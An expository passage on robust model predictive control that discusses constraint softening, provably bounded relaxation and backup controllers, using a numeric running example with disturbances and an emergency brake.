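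Softening replaces a strict limit with a penalty for exceeding it, which keeps the optimisation problem solvable. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* compares its robust controller with a soft-constrained one, which oscillated and significantly violated safety-critical limits. The soft-constrained controller also lacked the robust one's optimised feedback, so softening may not explain the whole difference.

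A solvable optimisation problem does not guarantee safety. If the designer relaxed the state limit in the running example from 12 to 14, the safe set would stay the same, because the input limit determines its size. Repeated disturbances of 1.2 would still take the state from 10.2 past the relaxed limit, in eight steps instead of six. Softening the state limit can restore a guarantee when the input is strong enough. With a state limit of 5, for example, the same error in the noise bound could take the state to 5.2, but a controller using the corrected bound could then guarantee a return within the limit at the next step.

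Some methods relax soft constraints within proven limits. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) relaxes some constraints up to a stated maximum while keeping others strict, and proves safety and recursive feasibility for the relaxed set. *Robust Closed-Form Control for MIMO Nonlinear Systems* (2025) relaxes soft constraints when they conflict with hard ones. Once the conflict permanently ends, the system satisfies the original soft constraints again within a finite time. These guarantees suit a comfort range inside a strict safety limit, but they require the strict limit to be enforceable under the actual disturbances.

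A backup controller restores a guarantee only if its assumptions still hold. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) switches to a robust tube controller when a model update makes the main problem infeasible. Both controllers use the same disturbance set, so the backup protects against failed adaptation but not against a wrong noise bound. Planning from the predicted state instead of the measured one, which Fiacchini and colleagues criticise, keeps the optimisation running but does not by itself bring the real state back to safety.

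In the running example, a backup with the same input limit cannot guarantee recovery from 10.2. An emergency brake with a limit of 3.5 instead of 3 could hold any state up to 11.5 under a noise bound of 1.2. The controller must also detect the problem in time, which is the purpose of online checks such as the one Fisac and colleagues used on their quadrotor. With known dynamics and exact measurements, the controller can detect noise above the assumed bound one step after it occurs, when the emergency brake would still be able to hold the state at 10.2.
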